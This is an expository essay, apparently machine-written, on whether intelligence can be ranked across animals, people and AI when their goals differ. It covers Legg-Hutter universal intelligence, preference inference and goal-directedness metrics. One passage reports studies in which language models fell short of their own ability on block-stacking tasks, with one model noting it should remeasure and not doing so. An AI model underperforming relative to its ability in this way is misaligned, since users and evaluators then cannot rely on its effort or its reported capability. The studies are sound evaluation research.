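# Whether intelligence can be ranked across species and artificial systems when their goals differ

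## What the question asks

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists apply the word "intelligence" to people, other animals and machines. Most accounts of intelligence have something to do with achieving goals, and people, other animals and machines have different goals. It is therefore not obvious that they can all be ranked from least to most intelligent, though researchers in these fields tend to write as if they can.

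A honeybee carries nectar to its hive, a raven hides scraps of meat, a person studies for a nursing exam, and an AI agent looks for the fault that makes a company's website crash. The AI agent might be a language model that can run programs as well as write text. All four are agents in a broad sense, because each senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal.

*The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) discusses bees, corvids (the crow family, which includes ravens), people and AI systems together. It describes bees and corvids as intelligent because they reach their goals in varying environments and despite different challenges. But "which is more intelligent?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ.

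### Three readings

On one reading, the question is how well each agent achieves its own goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined human intelligence in roughly this way, as skill in attaining whatever you want in life, within your society and culture. One person may want good grades and another a career in basketball. *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), includes Sternberg's definition among ten collected from psychologists. A score of this kind is an own-goal score. A bee that comes home full from nearly every trip scores very well, while a person who wants to pass a nursing exam but fails scores badly, even though the person can read the exam questions and the bee can't.

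Alternatively, a tester can give every agent the same goals, which yields a common-goal score. School exams, puzzle boxes for birds and coding tests for AI systems all work this way. The ranking then depends on which goals the tester picks. If the task is to find a clover patch from another bee's dance, the honeybee wins. If it is to fish food out of a tube with a stick, the raven might succeed, but the bee and an AI agent without a body could not. Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, suspect that people put themselves above other animals because people have defined intelligence by the tasks they care about. They point out that dogs are much better than we are with sounds and smells.

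The remaining reading concerns capacity across many possible goals, including goals that the agent has never had and that no tester has thought of setting. On this reading, what matters about the raven is how wide a range of problems it could solve if it tried, rather than its success with the meat or its score on one puzzle box. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take this view of general intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. On their account, an agent has more general intelligence the more kinds of goals it can reach by using information, and the more kinds of surroundings it can reach them in.

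A claim about capacity across goals covers countless test sessions that never took place, so it goes beyond a common-goal score, which records only what happened in some sessions. The two are easily confused because testers usually have only a finite list of scores from which to estimate the capacity.

### Agents, environments, goals and rewards

A goal is a state or outcome that an agent's behaviour serves to bring about or maintain, such as a full honeycomb or a website that stays up. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. Formal models represent a goal with a reward, which is a number the agent receives from the environment that indicates how good its present situation is.

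Legg and Hutter illustrate the arrangement with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: none, one or two. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing, so the reward is either one dollar or zero. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. With fair coins, exactly one head shows half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads more than two times in three, "two" is the best guess, and a player who can learn will notice this after some rounds and switch.

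Rewards make it possible to set a task without language. An examiner can explain a task to a person, but nobody can explain one to a dog in that way, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every machine would understand instructions. A designer could build a goal into the machine, but it would then have only that goal. Reward is more flexible. In a narrow sense the dog always wants the same thing, a treat, but a trainer can set it almost any problem by changing what earns the treat.

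Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback of testing animals with rewards. The animal must work out what the task is as well as solve it, so a poor result may reflect trouble with either, or a lack of interest in the reward.

### Capacity and performance

That last condition causes much of the difficulty in comparing species. An agent's performance is what it does on a given test, while its capacity is what it could do if it tried. Suppose that two species face an identical problem, and one solves it while the other fails. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) lists several explanations that an experimenter has to exclude before attributing the result to a difference in intellect. The species that failed may find the reward less appealing, have worse eyesight, or lack the hands that the apparatus requires. Comparative psychologists (those who study how species differ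 in behaviour and mental abilities) call such features contextual variables, because they change performance without reflecting ability. The experimenter can't simply make these variables equal for every species. For example, there is no fact about how many hours without food would make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat.

An agent may score badly because it could not do the task or because it did not want to. An agent that could not do the task may still have understood it. Shevlin and colleagues note that animals differ in how well they can hold back an impulse, and that this affects their results on many kinds of tasks. A bird that grabs at visible food through a transparent barrier may understand barriers but fail to stop itself.

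Legg and Hutter considered the extreme case of an agent with no desire to use its intelligence on anything around it. They left such intelligence out of their account because it would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable when building a measure, but harder to justify when comparing a raven with a person. An agent with only a little interest in the test is a far more common problem than an agent with none, and its score will look just like that of a less able agent.

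### A working definition and a rival

Legg and Hutter looked for what their ten definitions had in common. In all of them, an individual deals with an external situation, problem or environment. The individual can succeed or profit, which implies a goal. The stress on learning and adaptation implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter drew on these features to write a definition that many later authors have used as their starting point. It equates intelligence with how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

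Legg and Hutter also formalised their definition as a measure called universal intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, still uses the idea. It treats Legg-Hutter intelligence as a continuum whose endpoint is a theoretical agent that maximises the score.

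Legg and Hutter's definition does not settle whose goals count. They remark that individuals' goals may vary, which fits Sternberg and a score based on each agent's own goals. But their formal version measures success at goals that come from outside the agent, because each environment supplies the reward. People who accept the definition can therefore still disagree about the bee.

Rival definitions centre on learning. The shortest, which Legg and Hutter quote from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, is "the capacity to acquire capacity". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes the idea more exact. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. Suppose a raven learns to open a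 new kind of latch after five attempts and an AI agent after fifty thousand, and both then open it every time. Their skill is equal, but if they also started with comparable knowledge, Chollet's definition makes the raven more intelligent, at least for tasks involving latches.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, divide definitions of advanced AI into those based on what a system can already do and those based on what it can learn to do. They favour learning, partly because it has an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task. They place Legg and Hutter's definition in the first group.

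The two camps may be closer than that suggests. An agent in an unfamiliar environment earns little reward until it learns how the environment works, so slow learners lose reward under Legg and Hutter's measure too. When Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, they treat the question as a matter of time scale. Handling a hard problem immediately is mostly a sign of experience, while handling it eventually may take only blind trial and error. They want to capture something in between, which is learning as quickly as the problem allows. The two camps still differ, because Chollet discounts skill that comes from prior knowledge or enormous amounts of practice, while Legg and Hutter's measure gives full credit to an agent that already knows what to do when it enters an environment.

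Comparing how well the raven and the AI agent learn still raises the question of goals, because someone has to choose the tasks they should improve at.

### Rankings, partial orders and scales

"More intelligent than" is a comparison, and comparisons can have more or less structure. The order in which runners finish a race is a full ranking, because for any two runners, one finished ahead of the other. The ranking doesn't show whether the gap between them was a second or an hour.

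Comparing flats often gives only a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs can be ordered and others cannot. Suppose a tenant cares only about rent and floor space. A flat that is both cheaper and larger than another is better. A flat that is cheaper but smaller is neither better nor worse until the tenant decides how much an extra square metre is worth. Agents can be ranked clearly when one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A person does not dominate a honeybee if there is even one task at which the bee does better.

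*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between concepts that classify (metal or not), compare (warmer) and measure (temperature). A measurement gives the size of a difference as well as its direction. Carnap thought that measuring concepts are generally the most useful to science because laws can connect their values with other quantities. But he also knew of quantities that psychologists had defined by an exact test and later dropped because they found no laws connecting them with anything else.

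An IQ score only shows where someone stands within a human population. Test designers fix the average at 100 and usually set one standard deviation at 15 points, so a score of 115 means roughly that the person did better than 84 per cent of the comparison group. Legg and Hutter rejected this type of measure for machines because machines' results could differ by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but a program that beats him is not especially hard to write, so calling him "good at chess" means that he is good for a human.

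How much structure a ranking needs depends on the claim. Saying that a raven is more intelligent than a bee requires only an ordering of those two. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who argue against any single scale of intelligence, observe that a curve showing exponential growth in machine intelligence needs intelligences in a linear order on its vertical axis. It also needs numbers with meaningful sizes, because a ranking alone can't show that intelligence has doubled.

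### The ladder of species

For most of its history, the comparison of animal minds had a complete ranking available. Aristotle arranged nature on a scale that rose from lifeless things through plants and animals to human beings, and later writers called it the *scala naturae*, the ladder of nature. The language of the scale survived Darwin's theory of descent, which should have ended the idea. *Map, Scale, and Tree in Darwin, Haeckel and Co* collects phrases from Darwin's 1871 book on human descent, including "some animals extremely low in the scale". Darwin also used a scale to reason about instincts and mental faculties. John Bascom's 1878 book, the first American one devoted to comparative psychology, was subtitled *The Growth and Grades of Intelligence*, according to *The origin of the phrase comparative psychology*.

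Nearly a century later, the summary of *The Evolution of Intelligence*, a 1965 Scientific American article by the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, still placed animals on "various rungs of the evolutionary ladder". Bitterman had tested goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one procedure, the experimenter repeatedly switches which of two choices is rewarded, to see whether the animal gets quicker at changing over. Rats got quicker, but Bitterman concluded at the time that goldfish did not. Bitterman classified the other species' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike", and wrote that new modes of adjustment appear as one ascends "the phyletic scale".

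William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in 1969. As Macphail recounts their argument, evolution has the shape of a tree, and every living species sits at the tip of a branch, none higher or lower than another. Rats and goldfish, for example, descend from a common ancestor that was neither, and their lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since. A row of living animals from fish to monkey therefore does not show how intelligence evolved, because its members do not form a line of descent. The honeybee, the raven and the person are distant cousins in the same way, and the AI agent is not on the tree.

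Macphail accepted this criticism but did not think it ruled out every ranking. He thought it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems, provided nobody assumed that the less successful species resembled the other's ancestors. The comparative psychologist Gary Greenberg went further in a reply to Campbell and Hodos, defending a modified *scala naturae* based on levels of complexity. Both proposals rest on what animals are like now and what they can do, which experimenters have to find out by testing because they cannot infer it from a family tree.

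## Judging each agent by its own goals

Scoring an agent by its own goals avoids penalizing it for failing at something it never wanted to do. A honeybee that ignores a puzzle box, for example, may have no use for what is inside. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, compares a test to a game. The tester assumes that the player wants to win, but the player may be using the game as part of its own plans.

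### Survival and success in life

In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, the philosopher Oisin Deery argues that a species' survival needs most fundamentally shaped its intelligence and are the proper measure of it. On this view, testing bees on tool use measures them against needs they never had.

Deery argues that because evolution did not shape artificial systems, their designers would have to supply some equivalent, and thinks it is unclear how anyone could. If so, nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way an evolved animal is. This conclusion depends on where an agent's goals come from as well as how well it meets them. Someone who judges agents only by their success could score an AI agent on the goal its user gave it, such as keeping a website up. Bruiger would object that a system with no stake in its own survival is a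 tool, and that its intelligence belongs to the people who made it.

Survival is a poor basis for ranking intelligence, though. Bruiger also defines biological intelligence as the ability to survive, and accepts that all living things are then "tautologically successful". Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* similarly treats every living species as our equal in the "success game", because each still exists. Counting individuals, or the years a species has lasted, would break the tie between bees, ravens and people, but bacteria would then rank extremely high. Species could also score well because they have thick shells or lay many eggs, which has little to do with intelligence.

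People's goals vary more than survival needs do. In Sternberg's theory of "successful intelligence", each person's own goals set the standard for intelligence, and people succeed partly by making the most of their strengths and by correcting or working around their weaknesses. Someone who did badly at school but now runs a thriving restaurant may be highly intelligent by this standard, if they wanted to run a restaurant. But some people aim for less than others, and someone who wants only a quiet job and a warm house may get both with very little skill.

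### A thermostat and a doctor

The problem is easier to see with a thermostat, which counts as an agent in the broad sense used here because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) mentions the thermostat as a standard example of a system that people describe as "trying" to do something, whether or not anything inside it represents a goal.

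Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within its target range 95 per cent of the time, in a climate so mild that the room would stay in range 90 per cent of the time without it. Suppose also that a doctor cures 60 per cent of patients who have a serious disease. Without treatment, 20 per cent would recover, and the best possible treatment would cure 80 per cent. The thermostat has the higher raw score.

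That seems unfair to the doctor, because most of the thermostat's success would have happened anyway. An obvious correction is to measure how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

rescaled score = (achieved − baseline) / (best − baseline)

| Agent | Baseline | Achieved | Best | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 90% | 95% | 100% | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Doctor | 20% | 60% | 80% | 40/60 = 0.67 |

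The doctor now scores higher. But suppose someone moves the thermostat to a colder town, where the room would be in range only 10 per cent of the time without it, and it still keeps the room in range 95 per cent of the time. Its rescaled score rises to 85/90, or 0.94, again higher than the doctor's, though it still follows the same rule of switching on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

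Rescaling corrects for how much of the success would have come without the agent, but not for how hard the rest was to achieve. A one-sentence rule can close most of the thermostat's gap, while closing the doctor's takes years of training and judgement about many different patients. Both gaps run from 0 to 1, so closing half of either gives the same score.

One could weight each goal by its difficulty, perhaps by counting how many other agents could reach it or by measuring the length of the simplest rule that achieves it. This might well give sensible answers, but it would need a single scale of difficulty for heating rooms, curing patients and finding nectar. An agent's score would then depend on that scale as well as on its own goals.

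### The same problem in economics

Economists meet a similar difficulty when they compare how much different people gain from something. They represent how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another with numbers called utilities. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 for going to a concert and 0 for staying at home, while Ben's is 1 and 0. These numbers don't show that Ann would gain more from the only ticket, because multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 100 would make his gain seem larger than hers without changing any choice they predict.

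*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that, in formal models, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. This is harmless for a single agent, because its preferences stay in the same order. But when we compare two agents, we can't work out from their behaviour how to convert one agent's reward scale into the other's.

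One way to compare Ann and Ben anyway is to set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This assumes that the distance between worst and best matters equally to everyone, which may be false if Ben is hard to please or hard to upset. The rescaled own-goal score similarly assumes that going from baseline to best is an equal achievement for every agent. But there may be more hope of measuring difficulty than enjoyment, because Ben's enjoyment is partly private, while anyone can observe how many agents manage to cure a disease.

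### Working out what an agent wants

So far the goals have been given, but in practice someone has to find out what the agent wants before scoring it. The doctor might want to cure patients, earn the respect of colleagues or get home by six, and would score differently on each. Unlike a raven, a doctor can at least answer questions about these goals, though not always accurately.

The usual approach is to infer the goal from behaviour. Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences". AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for finding a reward that would make the observed behaviour sensible. The simplest versions assume that the agent always takes the best action. Others allow for occasional random mistakes.

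Many human mistakes aren't random, however. A person who wants to give up smoking may light a cigarette every evening, and a method that expects only random mistakes will conclude that this person wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann's general objection to revealed preferences is that someone who fails to achieve an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. To identify the goal, an observer therefore also needs to know how competent the agent is at pursuing it, which is what an own-goal score is supposed to measure.

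### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann studied an easier version of this problem for the observer, who already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a "planner", which is the process that turns a reward into behaviour, including the agent's biases and mistakes.

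"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward. A doctor who keeps choosing treatments that work could be a competent person who wants to cure patients or an incompetent one who wants them to stay ill.

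Most people would reject the second story as absurd, and a natural way to justify this is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann made "simple" precise by using the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. They then described three explanations that nobody would accept but that are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

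- The doctor wants nothing, and merely behaves this way.
- The doctor's only goal is to do exactly what the doctor does, and the doctor achieves it perfectly.
- The doctor's only goal is to avoid doing exactly that, and the doctor fails every time.

To see why these are short, take the shortest explanation that fits the doctor's behaviour, whatever it is. Running it as a program produces the behaviour. A few extra lines of code can then turn the behaviour into a goal of doing exactly that. The absurd explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one, at least in any reasonable programming language. (Someone could design a strange language in which it was longer.)

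The doctor's own-goal score depends on which of these explanations we use. If the doctor's goal is to do what the doctor does, the score is a perfect 1. If the doctor is trying to avoid doing it, the score is the lowest possible. If the doctor wants nothing, the achieved, baseline and best values are all equal, and the formula divides zero by zero.

Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. The sensible explanation of a doctor's behavior is that the doctor wants cures and is fairly skilled at achieving them. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little extra code, and the reversed explanation fits the same behavior: the doctor wants illness and systematically picks the worst actions for causing it.

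Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every human bias and its exact size. Even a well-known bias takes many details to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

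This part of the argument is less convincing. A complicated explanation may still be the shortest one if people's behaviour does come from goals and biased ways of pursuing them. The laws of physics are complicated too, and physicists still hope that they are the simplest account of what we observe. But the point about opposites holds without the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its reversed version would be almost as short.

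### What could narrow the options

People nevertheless judge what each other's goals are all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation alone, for example about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many labelled examples an observer would need to separate an agent's goals from its biases. In the optimistic one, a few examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for an algorithm to use the information about what people want in psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, goals and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that some biases resemble tastes more than they resemble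 other biases. The boundaries of a goal can also be vague. Someone who eats only when hungry might have a goal of eating that comes and goes, or a permanent goal of eating when hungry.

Knowing how an agent works can also help. Nobody believes that a thermostat is trying to freeze the room and failing, because its maker can explain what the dial does. In a harder example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in, and two goals that are opposites in this situation could explain why. She may want the money and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he must hold the winning pair.

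If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and stay in when that estimate is high, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in when that estimate is low. Reading the code would show which version Alice is only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest.

Physiology can help in a similar way with animals. Signs of hunger in the body are some evidence of whether an animal that ignored food wanted it, though motivation causes other problems in animal tests. The naming problem is worse when interpreting a brain, because nobody has labelled its parts. Even with a perfect model of a brain, we would need a rule for deciding which states are goals.

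Researchers can look inside language models more easily. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave a coding model a list of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and looked for an internal signal of which task it would do next. They found such a signal in 122 of the model's attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. When they fed the signal into a separate run of the model, it produced plain English descriptions of the coming task. More than 90 per cent of these descriptions matched what the model did next, even three tokens (words or pieces of words) before it began the task.

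They also copied the signal into a program in a different language, where it usually made the model carry out the same task in new code. The signal is therefore more than a record of the exact words to come. But the prompt had listed the tasks, so the experiment showed which of several known goals was active, and finding a goal that nobody had specified would be harder.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

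A different approach measures how strongly an agent's behaviour indicates that it has a goal at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does, and measures how much it helps.

They begin with a possible goal, such as a mouse getting cheese. For each level of success that an agent could have, they construct the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so that the model assumes nothing except the goal and the level. They then find which of these models best predicts the mouse's actual moves. The score is the average amount by which it beats random guessing:

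score = average of [log(probability the model gave to the move made) − log(1 / number of possible moves)]

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores zero. Multiplying the value of the cheese by ten does not change these scores.

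The measure also tends to give success a lower score when the goal is easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored an optimal agent at each size. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Apart from the slight rise at the end, they fell as the goal became easier, because more ways of behaving would have achieved it.

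The score is not a measure of intelligence. An agent can score higher because it faces more decisions or has more options at each. A hundred choices between left and right, for example, allow a maximum of about 69. A doctor could outscore a thermostat partly by having more treatments to choose from. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random results would fix this.

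The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that behaves consistently looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, which is the same problem as with the absurd doctor. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude the agent's actions and look at their effects. If they overlook the effect that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises measures of this kind more broadly, arguing that they falter when goals are vague, when there is uncertainty and when several agents interact.

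### Tests on language models

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to do so. They used the same formula as for the thermostat and the doctor, but defined "best" as the result that this particular model would get if it made full use of its abilities. The baseline is acting at random. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing as well as it can.

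The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately asked each model to estimate a block's height, to see how well it could measure when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would have built with measurements of that quality. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's real ones 16, the model would score 0.5.

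Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Encouragement to "really go for it" helped the one model the researchers tried it on, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at stacking blocks as instructed, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers, so its score was low.

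This may not be a lack of motivation. A model may fail to combine skills that it has separately, although the researchers found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. The small tasks also may not bring out a model's full ability. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model with those goals might have good reason to stop measuring, and it could score high on its own goals while scoring low on the tower.

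An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids with walls, one step at a time. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. It could also be distracted by a useless key. When it needed the key to open a door, it always fetched it and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs.

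Arghal and colleagues then trained a separate program to use the model's internal activity to reconstruct its map of the grid, including the walls, the goal and the model's own position. The reconstructed maps were blurry and often wrong, but on average 57.9 per cent of the model's bad moves would have been good ones if the map had been right. This suggests that many of its errors came from an inaccurate map, and that it was still heading for the goal's location on that map. Some of the bad moves must have fit the maps by chance, since there were only four possible moves. Altering the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the researchers have not yet shown that it uses these maps to choose them.

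## Judging all agents by the same goals

Scoring agents by their own goals requires finding out what those goals are, and it can favour agents with very limited goals. A tester can avoid both problems by setting every agent the same goals. A thermostat would then have to play chess and find its way through mazes as well as heat a room, and it would fail at nearly every task.

The best-known measure of this kind, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, is a single number that combines an agent's results in every environment a computer could simulate.

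### How the agent learns what the goal is

In this model, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent can base each action on everything that has happened so far. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent observes that it is cold, warm or hot, and receives a reward of 0, 1 or 0.3 respectively. The model places no limits on how the agent works internally, so it could be a computer program or a person pushing buttons.

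The agent may not understand language, so it has to learn from rewards, as a dog in training does, that it should keep warm without overheating. Legg and Hutter assume that every agent tries to get as much reward as possible, so its goal depends only on what earns the reward and is therefore part of the environment. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments, even though the pieces move in the same way.

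### Expected reward, complexity and the formula

An agent's result in one environment is V, its total reward averaged over many attempts, because chance may affect what the agent does or what happens next. Suppose an environment rewards the agent each time it switches between moving up and moving down, and the reward starts at 1/2 and halves every round. An agent that always switches gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. An agent that moves at random switches half the time, so its V is 0.5. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which also means they don't have to choose how much to discount later rewards.

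Legg and Hutter include every such environment that is computable, meaning that a program could work out the probability of each observation and reward. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight in the final score. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, which they justify with Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter use the example of a common intelligence test question, which asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 next. We prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same kind of choice, since many explanations fit what it has seen so far. Legg and Hutter want a test in which agents that favor the simple explanation do better on average, even if that explanation is sometimes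 wrong.

An environment's complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so simpler environments have a lower K. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment of complexity 2 has a weight of 1/4, and one of complexity 5 has a weight of 1/32.

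The agent's score is the sum of its weighted results:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one, since it could have elaborate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubts that Occam's razor supports this weighting. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), he accepts that a shorter program is better as the answer to a question, but in Legg and Hutter's measure the programs are the questions, and longer ones arguably deserve more weight because they are harder. The weights would still have to shrink towards zero eventually, because infinitely many environments share a limited total weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, although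 it treats the measure as a serious attempt to compare people, animals and machines.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and practical versions have to approximate it.

### Where particular agents rank

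Legg and Hutter could still compare some agents by reasoning about the formula. An agent that acts at random has the lowest score of any agent that isn't trying to do badly. It gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it misses even the simplest patterns.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low. It earns a lot of reward in the chess environment but little anywhere else, and the chess environment has little weight because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe.

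A very simple learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This beats the random agent in almost every environment. It would not master the game of switching between up and down, though, because the right move depends on the agent's previous move, which the table leaves out. A learner that remembers the last two rounds can solve that game and ranks higher, and one that also looks further ahead ranks higher still.

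AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, treats the simpler ones as more probable, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could do this. AIXI gets the maximum score by construction, because it chooses its actions using the same weights that the measure uses to score them. *From AGI to ASI* ranks it above artificial superintelligence, both in general ability and in how little data it needs.

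Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, so they thought people might not score especially high compared with some learning programs.

### An example with two environments

Suppose that only two environments matter. One contains a lever and has complexity 2, while the other is a maze and has complexity 5. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) A generalist earns 0.6 with the lever and 0.5 in the maze. A specialist earns only 0.1 with the lever but a perfect 1.0 in the maze. Their scores are:

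- generalist: 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/32 = 0.166
- specialist: 0.1 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.056

The generalist scores about three times as high. But a program's length depends on its language, so Legg and Hutter define complexity relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A machine with a built-in command for mazes could simulate the maze with a very short program, but might need a longer one for the lever.

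Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, show how to build a machine of this sort. For almost any environment, they can give it and a twin with the opposite rewards any two different complexities, by reserving a code of the right length for each. The same method works for the lever and the maze. If the lever has complexity 5 and the maze has complexity 2, the order reverses:

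| Agent | Reward with lever | Reward in maze | Score if lever is simpler | Score if maze is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.166 | 0.144 |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Neither agent has changed. Both average 0.55 across the two environments, so the agent that does better in the more heavily weighted environment ranks higher.

### How much the reference machine matters

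Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, but they had some reason to think the effect would be limited. Any reference machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching machines therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity of any environment.

This limit is loose, however. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that a complexity can change by as many bits as the interpreter contains. An interpreter of 100 bits could therefore change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion. In the example, changing each complexity by three bits was enough to reverse the order.

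Hibbard showed how extreme the effect can be. For any environment, we can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and runs every other environment only from programs that begin with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and with enough zeros, all the others together have a weight of less than 1/1,000. An agent's universal intelligence is therefore almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks among the most intelligent agents by this measure.

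*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even AIXI can score close to the bottom. An AIXI designed around one reference machine starts with a particular action. The paper describes an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If another reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

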